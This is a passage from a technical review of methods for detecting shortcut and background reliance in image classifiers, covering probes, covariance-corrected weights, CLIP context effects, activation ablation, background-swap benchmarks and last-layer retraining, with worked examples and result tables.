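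The mixture also matters for one of the repairs they try, which subtracts the false-alarm direction f from the ordinary direction v, where both have length 1:

repaired v = v − (f · v) f

They then generate pictures that strongly activate each direction. For "car", the original direction produced vegetation and pieces of road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction. For "dog", the same subtraction would remove some of what dogs share with other animals, which a classifier can reasonably use. The evidence for this repair is pictures, with no measurement of how well the repaired directions work.

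The ordinary directions capture something about their objects. Moving a representation along the "dog" direction raised the probability of ImageNet's dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. It also raised the probability of primates more often than that of most classes, which is consistent with the direction partly representing animals in general.

### Tying a probe to the object

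Outlines of the objects make it possible to check where a probe's evidence comes from. The activations here form a grid, with one list of numbers for each position in the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split the probe's output into a contribution from each position:

contribution of position p = v_p · z_p + (bias / number of positions)

Here z_p is the list of activations at that position and v_p is the matching part of the probe's direction. The contributions add up exactly to the probe's output, and plotting them over the image gives a localisation map. For cars, the ordinary probe relied on the lower parts, such as wheels, and on the road beneath. For buildings, it often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The pictures that most activated the probe did not reveal this.

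They also used the outlines to train new probes. One kind learns a direction whose localisation map matches the object's outline. Another averages that direction with the ordinary one. Separately, pooling makes a probe use the same weights at every position, so it can't learn a special rule for the upper corner.

The evaluation of the probes replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the object. It also measured the share of positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline.

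| Probe | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background | Share of evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of ordinary and outline, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe was barely better than guessing. Some of its drop in accuracy may come from the pasted pictures looking unlike anything in the network's training data. But the probe trained on outlines lost only 4.3 points on the same pictures, so they still contained usable information about the object.

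The remedies help a little. The best probe reached 60.7% on random backgrounds, and at least three quarters of the positive evidence still fell outside the outline. That share is hard to judge without knowing how much of the picture each object fills, since even a probe that spread its evidence evenly would place much of it inside the outline of a large object. Training with the outlines also favoured textures. For "car", the resulting probe responded to shiny metal, which is also found on other objects, such as kettles.

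Their last measure checks whether a direction stays stable when the picture changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a horizontal flip, a conversion to grey or a new background. If the change moves the representation by Δz, and v has length 1, the score is

1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Every probe scored above 0.9, and the pooled probe trained on outlines did best, with 0.993 for new backgrounds. But a random direction would also score above 0.99 while detecting nothing, because in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions it is almost perpendicular to any given change. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

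More training images also improved the ordinary probes and those trained on outlines. Adding images is probably the simplest remedy, since a larger collection contains more cars away from roads.

### A weight is not a signal

A decoded weight can mislead even when a feature has no connection to the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurements of brain activity. Let y be the condition that the classifier has to detect, +1 or −1, and let n be an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat:

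x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives y exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who decoded these weights would report "x₁ and not x₂", although x₂ contains no information about the condition.

The same thing could happen with photographs. Suppose one entry of a representation responds to both white plumage and bright light, and another responds only to bright light. A good classifier for white birds would subtract the second entry from the first, so a decoder might describe the class as "white plumage, not bright" even if white birds are equally common in bright and dim photographs.

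The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two conditions differ only in the first measurement, but the best weights are (1, 2) because the second measurement helps cancel noise in the first. Forcing many of the weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a model with few non-zero weights can still extract a signal that is present in many measurements. Wong and colleagues' sparse layers are easier to read than ordinary ones, but their weights can mislead in the same way.

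The solution is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the measurements vary together. If y has variance 1 and n has variance s², the variance of x₁ is 1 + s², the variance of x₂ is s², and their covariance is s². With weights (1, −1), this gives

first entry: (1 + s²) × 1 + s² × (−1) = 1

second entry: s² × 1 + s² × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. In general, each entry is the covariance between one measurement and the model's output. Haufe and colleagues ran simulations with 64 measurements and a known signal. The raw weights of a logistic regression correlated with the true signal at 0.44 to 0.76, depending on how they constrained the weights. After the correction, the correlation was at least 0.96.

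### What the correction loses

The corrected vector describes what varies with the model's output, which may differ from what the model uses. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the classifier uses x₂ to cancel the disturbance, and replacing x₂ with its average value would prevent this. The corrected vector does not show that the classifier depends on x₂.

Scenery that is correlated with the object causes a more serious problem. In the waterbird example, the variance of o is 2, the variance of b is 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Applying the correction to three possible classifiers gives these results, rescaled so that the larger entry is 1.

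| Classifier | Weights (bird, water) | Corrected (bird, water) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird | (1, 0) | (1, 0.45) |
| Best rule for these images | (1, 1.47) | (1, 0.71) |
| Uses only the water | (0, 1) | (0.90, 1) |

The raw weights separate the three classifiers perfectly. The correction makes them look much more alike and gives the bird-only classifier a substantial water component of 0.45, which is the slope that contaminated concept-to-text's regression.

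As with that regression, the water component would disappear only on images where bird and background match half the time, so the correction needs the same varied images that would have exposed the shortcut. Haufe and colleagues accept that correlated signals remain inseparable. They add that data analysis cannot determine whether a link is natural, as when two brain processes work together, or was created by a badly designed experiment.

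### Detecting a concept and adding it

To find shortcuts, it may be better to correct the concept direction and leave the class direction unchanged. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) gives every concept a detector direction, which extracts the concept from a representation, and a signal direction, along which the representation moves when more of the concept is present. A probe's weights give the detector direction, but measuring a concept's influence on a prediction requires the signal direction.

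In the plumage example, brighter light raises both entries equally, so its signal direction is (1, 1). The best detector for light uses only the second entry, so its direction is (0, 1). The dot product of the class direction, (1, −1), with the detector is −1, which wrongly suggests that bright light lowers the score. Its dot product with the signal direction is 0, which is correct because the classifier cancels the light completely.

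*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) estimates the signal direction by subtracting the average representation of images without the concept from the average of those with it. The paper tests this by inserting artificial concepts into medical images, such as a printed timestamp in 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin cancer dataset. The true direction is then the difference between the representations of the same image with and without the timestamp. At all 13 VGG16 layers tested, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than a probe's weights were. The probe was better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, which is what it was trained to do.

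They also used the directions to make networks less sensitive to the timestamp, by training them further with a penalty on the product of the direction and the gradient of the prediction. They used a heatmap method to measure the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction. On VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of averages, but only to between 54% and 60% with directions from four kinds of probe. The share fell much less on the other two networks, from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

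A timestamp is an easy case because it has little to do with the rest of the picture. The difference of averages cancels only the features that are equally common in both sets of images. In the waterbird example, the average waterbird photograph is at (1, 0.9) and the average landbird photograph at (−1, −0.9). The difference is (2, 1.8), so the supposed signal for the bird contains almost as much water as bird. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the same weakness in real photographs. With random backgrounds, the difference of averages scored 53.5%, lower than any other method they tried, and more training images did not help. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show a pasture, the other one hardly changes the average. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

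### Finding pictures that differ only in the object

Comparing pairs of pictures that are identical except for the bird would isolate the bird's own signal. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, looked for such pairs while testing ways to name a network's internal features. They showed a vision-language model images that did and did not activate a feature, and asked it to describe the feature. They scored the description by how well the model could use it to predict which new images activated the feature. A random description would score about 50%.

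Using the most similar real images as the contrast worked worse than using random ones. On synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite pictures, similar images gave scores of 58.6% to 64.1%, and random images gave 65.9% to 69.6%. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real pictures differing only in the concept are rare. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the similar images might also have contained a weaker form of the concept.

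They then trained image generators to produce the missing pairs. This gave the best descriptions for faces (67.2%), where glasses and hats are easy to remove. The generated pairs did worse than random images on satellite pictures (65.2% against 69.6%) and tissue slides (60.5% against 68.4%). Many concepts in these pictures fill the whole image, and it is unclear what a satellite picture of open water should look like without the water. This is a problem for finding shortcuts, because many scene features are similarly hard to remove. For example, the lake behind a bird is harder to remove than the bird itself.

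The experiments also raise doubts about the common practice of naming a feature from the images that activate it most. For example, a feature for pale staining may respond most strongly to an empty slide. On tissue slides, descriptions based on the most activating images scored 63.6%, while those based on a broader selection of activating images scored 69.9%.

### How much correlation is too much?

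A probe can confuse a bird with its background even when the two don't always appear together. Mueller and colleagues used sentences instead of photographs to measure how much correlation several methods can tolerate. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They repeated some sentences to create a chosen correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and science. For each level of correlation, they trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and checked how closely the outputs of the probes and autoencoders followed each property.

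Probes worked equally well at all correlations up to 0.5 and got worse beyond that, but they still outperformed the autoencoders up to 0.9. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences in which some properties change, was stable at all correlations but started from a lower score than the probes.

For two equally common classes and two equally common backgrounds, the correlation is 2p − 1, where p is the share of images whose background matches their class. A correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of images match. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% match, so the correlation is close to 0.9. Many natural pairings, such as ships and water, probably also have correlations well above 0.5.

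The threshold of 0.5 isn't necessarily a general rule for images. The two-feature example has no such threshold, and the background matters less there when the representation shows the bird clearly. Tense and voice are probably very clear in a language model's activations, which would make a probe rely less on anything else. Mueller and colleagues also had hundreds of thousands of sentences, and so many exceptions, whereas Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes had 100 images. These differences may explain why Mueller and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about correlations unless they are nearly complete.

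Even when autoencoder features successfully separated the properties, Mueller and colleagues found that increasing the feature that best matched one property also changed others. On average, the combined effect on the other properties was larger than the effect on the intended one, even when the correlation in the training data was only 0.1. A feature that reliably detects scenery may therefore be a poor tool for removing it.

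### What CLIP credits

Many decoders get their concept directions from CLIP, whose training data contain many objects in their usual surroundings. Kazmierczak tested whether CLIP's similarity to the name of a part, such as "tail", depends on the part being visible. The test used three groups of pictures: a class that normally has the part, with the part visible; the same class with the part not visible; and a different class that lacks the part. The table gives the average similarity, multiplied by 100.

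| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

Changing the class affected the score a lot, but whether the part was visible had almost no effect. Pictures without the part scored higher than pictures with it in 40% to 50% of comparisons, compared with the 50% that random scores would produce. In CLIP, "tail" seems to mean something close to "the sort of animal that has a tail".

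The context in this test is the rest of the object, so the result doesn't directly show that CLIP finds a bird in a picture of an empty lake. Pictures with a missing part are also more often close-ups, which Kazmierczak notes may raise their scores. Still, the result makes it risky to treat a phrase's vector as the direction for that one thing. The vector for "firefighter" may well have a large fire-truck component. A classifier that used only the truck would then still respond to "firefighter", and BEE would list that word. The pictures of peafowl with firemen were valuable because they allowed an independent test of this possibility.

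Kazmierczak's method, CHILI, tries to divide CLIP's image-text similarity into an object part and a context part. The similarity is mostly a sum of contributions from the attention heads at each position in the image. CHILI compares each head's map with outlines of the named concepts and gives the head a weight from 0 to 1 based on how well they overlap. It counts that fraction of the head's contribution as object and the rest as context.

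The object part was slightly better than CLIP's undivided attention map at showing whether a part was visible. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.587 for monuments, 0.596 for ImageNet and 0.533 for birds, while the undivided map scored 0.550, 0.495 and 0.485. One likely reason the improvement was small is that CHILI weights whole heads. A head that usually responds to the object can also respond to the scenery around it, and CHILI would count most of that response as object.

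### When is the scene fair evidence?

Even a perfect separation of object and scene would not settle whether the classifier should ignore the scene. A ski is thin and often half buried, and snow helps distinguish it from a plank. A plate makes it more likely that a yellow tangle is pasta and not wool. People would disagree about whether these are shortcuts or sensible uses of context.

Definitions of a spurious feature don't settle how to separate the object from its scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose that a feature is spurious whenever it is not causally necessary. By that definition, wheels are spurious for "car", because a car without wheels is still a car. If only features outside the object are spurious, the answer depends on where the object ends, and people may disagree about whether a binding is part of the ski or sauce is part of the pasta.

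Neuhaus and colleagues offer a more practical criterion, which is whether the scene alone is enough to produce the label. Snow may reasonably strengthen the evidence for a ski, but an empty slope should not be labeled "ski", nor an empty plate "carbonara". This criterion rules out the worst errors, but it doesn't determine how much weight snow should have when a ski might be present.

The two-feature example suggests that the answer depends on where people will use the classifier. The bird-only rule and the rule that includes the background have the same average accuracy when the bird and background match in about 77% of images. The rule that includes the background is more accurate above that rate and less accurate below it. The ideal weight for the background is the one that fits the match rate where the classifier is used. On this view, snow is fair evidence for a ski, and the mistake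 is to give it a weight learned from holiday photographs when the classifier will sort pictures from a sports shop.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and ignoring context sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly. When Kazmierczak built classifiers on CHILI's object part alone, accuracy fell from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet, from 74.67% to 74.34% on monuments and from 65.05% to 64.90% on birds. CHILI removes context only partly, so removing all of it would probably lower accuracy more.

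The remaining disagreement is about which errors matter. In CelebA, a classifier that uses gender to predict hair color can have higher average accuracy, but it makes more errors on blond men. Someone who cares about average accuracy could accept gender as evidence while the correlation lasts, but someone who wants the classifier to work for blond men would have to reject it.

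## How can one check that the classifier relies on a decoded feature?

Decoding the word "snow" can't establish that a classifier uses snow to recognise skis, and whether it should use snow matters only if it does. bit-ml describes BEE's output as a shortlist of suspicious concepts to stress-test, which is fair for any decoder's output.

Finding a feature inside the network doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) isolated shortcut concepts in a network that had learned a shortcut, but the same visual patterns were still separable in a network trained without the shortcut. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object that methods that test only whether a layer encodes a concept also flag concepts merely correlated with the outcome.

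### Four tests on one classifier

The four common ways to change a feature and measure the effect on the score can give different results, as the waterbird example shows. The classifier's log-odds are 2o + 2.94b, where o measures the bird and b measures the background. A typical waterbird on water has o = 1 and b = 1, so its log-odds are 4.94.

| Test | Log-odds of "waterbird" | What it measures | Control |
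|---|---|---|---|
| Add water to a picture with no bird | 0 → 2.94 | Whether water alone can produce the label | Add something unrelated of the same size |
| Remove the water from the picture | 4.94 → 2 | How much this picture's score depends on water | Remove an equally large region that shows something else |
| Swap the water for land | 4.94 → −0.94 | The combined effect of losing water and gaining land | Swap in different water |
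| Replace b inside the network with its average | 4.94 → 2 | How much the later layers use b | Replace random features that are equally active |

Every row uses the same classifier, but only the swap makes it mislabel a waterbird. Someone who removed the water and checked only the label would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use water, so measuring the score is better.

The photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and BEE's pictures of peafowl with firemen were tests of the first kind. A feature that triggers a label on its own may still make little difference when the object is clearly visible. Removing a feature can fail to reveal its influence if a second cue supplies the same evidence. The result of ablation depends on the replacement value. The average of b is 0 over all the training images but 0.9 over waterbird images. Using 0.9 would leave the log-odds at 4.65 and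 make water look almost irrelevant.

One can check the test itself by planting a shortcut of known strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted one at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, and compared its explanation method's output with the loss of accuracy that the shortcut caused. As the classifier relied more on the shortcut, the method gave less weight to real concepts. The correlation was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes.

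In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), classifiers relied mostly on the object when the correlation with a background or color was low, and mostly on the background or color when it was high. The two-feature example predicts this, since the weight on b grows with the match rate. However, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that reliance also depends on how available a feature is to the network. So a test that detects a conspicuous planted mark could still miss a subtle cue.

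### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Removing a feature by hand requires knowing what to remove. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use the classifier itself to determine the edit. They start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code z and has a decoder D to turn the code back into an image. They then move the code in the direction that most lowers the classifier's output f_b:

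z_λ = z_0 − λ ∂f_b(D(z_0))/∂z

They increase λ until the classifier's output falls by 0.6 or starts to rise. The decoder keeps the altered image close to a plausible photograph.

They show the images before and after the change to a second classifier, f_1, which detects some other attribute, and compute

relative change = [f_1(D(z_λ)) − f_1(D(z_0))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z_0))]

A value near 1 means that both outputs fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the classifiers share features. A value of 0 means that the second classifier's output did not change, and a negative value means that it rose.

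Cohen and colleagues applied this to classifiers for 40 attributes of CelebA faces, averaging the results over 400 images per attribute. The relative change was low for "male" and "big nose", although they were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions. It was high for "pointy nose" and "smiling", which were only weakly correlated in the labels. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't reliably show which features a classifier uses. "Pointy nose" was also aligned with "arched eyebrows", which Cohen and colleagues consider a likely spurious correlation.

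The 40 classifiers share an encoder and differ only in their last-layer weights, so relative change is close to a comparison of class directions. For a small step, and ignoring the function that squeezes each output between 0 and 1, it is

relative change ≈ (w_1 · M w_b) / (w_b · M w_b)

where M describes how easily the decoder can produce each change in the representation. Suppose it can vary bird and water independently and equally easily, so that M drops out. A waterbird classifier with direction (1, 1.47) and a water detector with direction (0, 1) then have a relative change of 0.47. For a bird-only classifier, (1, 0), the value is 0, as it should be.

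But the water detector may have a shortcut of its own. If its direction is (0.5, 1) because it partly relies on birds, its relative change with the bird-only classifier is 0.5. Someone could then wrongly conclude that the bird-only classifier relies on water. Looking at the altered images helps, because the bird would change and the water would stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" classifier's output to the "smiling" classifier's output. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test, because they measured the shortcut with the same classifier they had used to plant it.

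The result also shows that relative change does not measure what share of a prediction depends on a feature. The eyebrow output fell by 0.97 for every 1 that the combined output fell, but it has a weight of only 0.3 in the combined output. Eyebrows therefore account for 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall, and smiling for the other 71%.

### Removing a feature inside the network

Editing a network's activations doesn't require making a convincing picture, but the choice of layer matters a lot. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studied this with pairs of images that differ only in one visual cue. The pairs came from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars. In the UrbanCars training images, the background and an extra object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Wang and Lu kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's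 score by at least 0.5. In Waterbirds, removing the background meant swapping it for the opposite kind.

They ran both images through the same network, either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. At one layer, they took the activations for the original image and replaced those at the cue's position with the ones from the other image. They then let the network finish and computed

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the image without the cue)

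A W of 1 means the replacement has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and a W of 0 means it has no effect. The measurement was repeated separately for each layer.

In 86% to 93% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network, W fell to 0.2 or lower and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers. The median point at which this began was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in". By then the cue's influence has spread to other positions, so replacing the original positions no longer removes that influence.

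The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" refers to removing a cue's activations after the network has begun to process the cue, not to removing the cue from the picture. If water is removed from a picture before the classifier receives it, the classifier can't use that water.

The controls support the main pattern. Replacing random regions or swapping in another background of the same kind did not reproduce it. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

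Some lock-in follows from the transformer's design, though. Wang and Lu never replace its summary vector, so replacing image patches after the last block can't change the prediction. The ResNet-50 result is more informative because that network averages over all positions at the end. If W is 0.2 at ResNet-50's last block on Waterbirds, 80% of the background's effect must come through positions that are more than three-quarters bird.

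If someone replaces the background positions in a late layer and the score barely changes, the classifier may still rely on the background. Replacing them in an early layer, or editing the picture, is a safer test.

One can also erase the feature at every position. Wang and Lu tried LEACE, which changes a representation as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from detecting a chosen concept. They measured how far the prediction remained from the one for the cue-free image, on a scale where 1 means no correction and 0 means an exact match. The table averages the results over both datasets and both networks.

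| Change to the activations | Probe's accuracy at detecting the cue | Remaining difference | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 | 61.8% |
| Set the cue's positions to zero | 75.8% | 0.47 | 78.8% |
| Set them to their average | 69.3% | 0.38 | 80.6% |
| LEACE at the cue's positions | 50.9% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| LEACE everywhere | 50.4% | 0.27 | 82.1% |
| Copy activations from the cue-free image | 55.2% | 0.19 | 84.2% |

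After LEACE, the probe did no better than chance, but the predictions still differed from the cue-free ones. With copied activations, the probe did slightly better than after LEACE, but the predictions were closer to the cue-free ones. Chance-level probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an ablation has removed the feature's influence.

However, the remaining difference includes any damage that the erasure does to information about the bird or car, as well as the cue's effect. Applying LEACE to the cue-free images too would measure that damage.

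Removing one cue can also leave another shortcut in place. Wang and Lu trained a module to reconstruct activations without a given cue and used it on UrbanCars. Correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and then correcting the extra object as well raised it to 80.1%.

### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which includes a useful control for background swaps. The dataset groups ImageNet objects into nine broad categories and places cut-out objects on new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from the same category as the object, and in another it comes from a random category. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's category.

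Wang and Lu report that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 76.2% on the original pictures, 72.8% with same-category backgrounds and 58.7% with random ones. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds of the same category therefore lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and using random categories lowered it by another 14.1. The network scored 60.1% without any natural background, so most of the loss came from missing helpful scenery and only a little from misleading scenery.

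An accuracy drop between two sets of photographs is harder to interpret when the sets differ in more than the feature being tested. CounterAnimals, a benchmark of 45 animal classes, divides photographs into an easy set and a hard set based on CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is supposed to test unusual backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi argue that much of the accuracy drop comes from other causes, such as unusual poses and confusion between similar species.

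Their method, Concept Cluster Importance, measures how much each region of an image contributes to CLIP's answer. It works in four steps:

1. Group the image's patches into clusters with similar vectors, such as the patches that show water.
2. Prevent the rest of the network from reading one cluster, in every layer.
3. Measure how much the similarity between the image and the class name falls.
4. Repeat this for each cluster, and divide each fall by the total to make a heatmap.

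Blocking from the first layer keeps the water from influencing other patches, which avoids the lock-in problem. The heatmaps also identify regions that matter to CLIP better than earlier methods do. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, accuracy fell faster with the heatmaps' rankings than with those of any other method they tried.

For each wrong answer, they checked whether the heatmap overlapped more with the object or the background. If it overlapped more with the object, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background was responsible for only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors. Background errors rose from 2.0% of all pictures in the easy set to 3.4% in the hard set, which explains about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy. Confusion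 between similar classes made up 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimals.

This is good evidence that accuracy alone can overstate background reliance, but the heatmap method can understate it. It measures similarity to the predicted class, while the classifier's choice depends on the difference between classes. Suppose CLIP mistakes a jaguar in grassland for a cheetah, with these invented contributions:

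| Region | "Cheetah" | "Jaguar" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Grassland | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The classifier predicted "cheetah" because of the grassland, since the cat alone would have scored higher as a jaguar. But the method would classify this as a confusion between similar animals, because the cat supplies 87% of the similarity to "cheetah". Mapping the difference between the two class scores would reveal such cases.

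### Eighteen versions of CLIP on new backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a benchmark that changes one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object into 20 kinds of background. They then changed the objects' size, viewpoint, orientation and position, for a total of 396,000 images.

New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with drops ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points depending on the class. The background caused 15.6% of the errors on these images, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the 9.1% rate also holds for ordinary photographs of these 33 classes, errors caused by the background explain about a fifth of the drop.

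Some of the rest may come from the editing model, which could have changed the animals as well as their surroundings. A good control would be to have that model draw each animal's usual background, as in ImageNet-9.

The table shows 8 of the 18 tested models. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the background's share of its errors.

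| Model | Training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Errors due to background | Background errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
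| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models still rely on backgrounds, and the last column supports this. The OpenAI models make background errors on about the same share of images regardless of size, and so do the two LAION models.

The paper's claim that carefully selected training data reduces background reliance has weaker support. Training on DataComp, an example the paper gives of such data, produces the lowest rate among the ViT-L/14 models in the table but the highest among the ViT-B/32 models.

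They also suggest that smaller patches reduce background reliance, and the DataComp models seem to show this. However, a model with 32-pixel patches divides a 256-pixel image into only 64 squares. Its heatmap can't follow the outline of a small animal, so some of the apparent background reliance may come from squares that cover both the animal and the background. The same problem affects their result for shrunken objects, where the background's share of errors rose to between 28% and 51%. A smaller object leaves more background for the heatmap to overlap with, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

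### Refitting only the class directions

None of these tests shows whether the problem lies in the class directions or in the encoder. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) suggests a way to find out, which is to keep the encoder fixed and fit a new last layer on images in which every combination of class and background is equally common. If accuracy on the worst group recovers, the encoder already captured the information about the object, and the old class directions gave too much weight to the background.

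In the two-feature example, refitting on balanced images gives the bird-only rule, which has a worst-group accuracy of 84.1%. If skewed training had also made the encoder's measure of the bird noisier, raising the variance of o from 1 to 4, refitting would reach only 69.1%. The 15-point difference would be due to the encoder.

Wang and Lu compared refitting with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. The results are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

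| Training | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| New last layer on balanced data | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| Whole network trained for its worst group | 91.0% | 68.9% |

On Waterbirds, refitting gained 14.0 points and training the whole network gained 15.2, which suggests that most of the correctable reliance was in the class directions. The UrbanCars result is less clear because both methods stayed below 70%. An encoder trained on balanced data from the start would be a better comparison.

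Wang and Lu also report that the refitted classifiers' predictions remained far from the cue-free ones, with differences of 0.61 on Waterbirds and 0.68 on UrbanCars. These figures are hard to trust. On Waterbirds, an unmodified classifier scores 0.89 when it should score 1 by the paper's definition, and a classifier that receives the image without the cue scores 0.36 when it should score 0.

Later work raised the possibility that refitting the last layer helps for some reason other than balanced data. Researchers had already found that a new last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when fitted to held-out images with the same imbalance as the training set. If refitting helps for another reason, an improvement wouldn't show that the old class directions gave too much weight to the background.

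Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that refitting on held-out images helps because of neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training images shrink towards their average. Held-out images would not have collapsed this way, so they might lead to better class directions. But the researchers found little sign of collapse during a normal length of training, and refitting did not beat ordinary training when the held-out images had the same group balance as the training images. They conclude that better group balance explains most of the improvement from refitting.

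This makes refitting a more convincing test, provided that one also fits a control last layer to the same number of images with the original imbalance. Only the improvement over that control is evidence about the background.

The test also needs labels for the suspected feature, so someone has to decode or guess it first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that there can be very few suitable images when data are scarce and the correlation is strong. Even Waterbirds has far fewer training images of waterbirds on land than a ResNet-50's class direction has entries to fit.

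When refitting works, one can subtract the new class direction from the old one and decode the difference. In the two-feature example, the waterbird direction changes from (1, 1.47) to (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1.47), which contains only the water feature. If the first decoding produced "water" but this difference decoded to something else, the original explanation would probably be wrong.

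## Does reading the model find shortcuts that data statistics, errors and heatmaps miss?

Before testing whether a classifier relies on a feature, people need a candidate feature to test. They can find one by decoding a class direction, but also by counting what appears in the training photographs, looking for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, or mapping which parts of a picture affect the score. Decoding is worth the effort only if it finds shortcuts that these other methods miss.

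### Counting words in the data

SpLiCE (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*) describes the photographs of a class without using any classifier trained on them. It represents each photograph's CLIP vector as a sum of vectors for a few words or phrases. The vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images.

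CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, so a sum of words can't come close to an image directly. The researchers therefore subtract the average image vector from each image and the average word vector from each word, then rescale the results to length 1. Call the adjusted image vector z, and let C be a matrix with one adjusted word vector in each column. SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

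‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + ...), with every weight zero or positive

The first term measures how badly the words reproduce the image, and the second penalises weight, so that only useful words get any. If the word vectors were all perpendicular, the solution for word j would be

w_j = max(0, c_j · z − λ)

If word vectors didn't overlap, then with λ = 0.25, words with similarities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20 to the image would get weights of 0.35, 0.10 and 0. Real word vectors do overlap, so a program has to find all the weights together. Finding them together also discourages near-synonyms, as in Zhou and colleagues' sum, and usually leaves 5 to 20 words.

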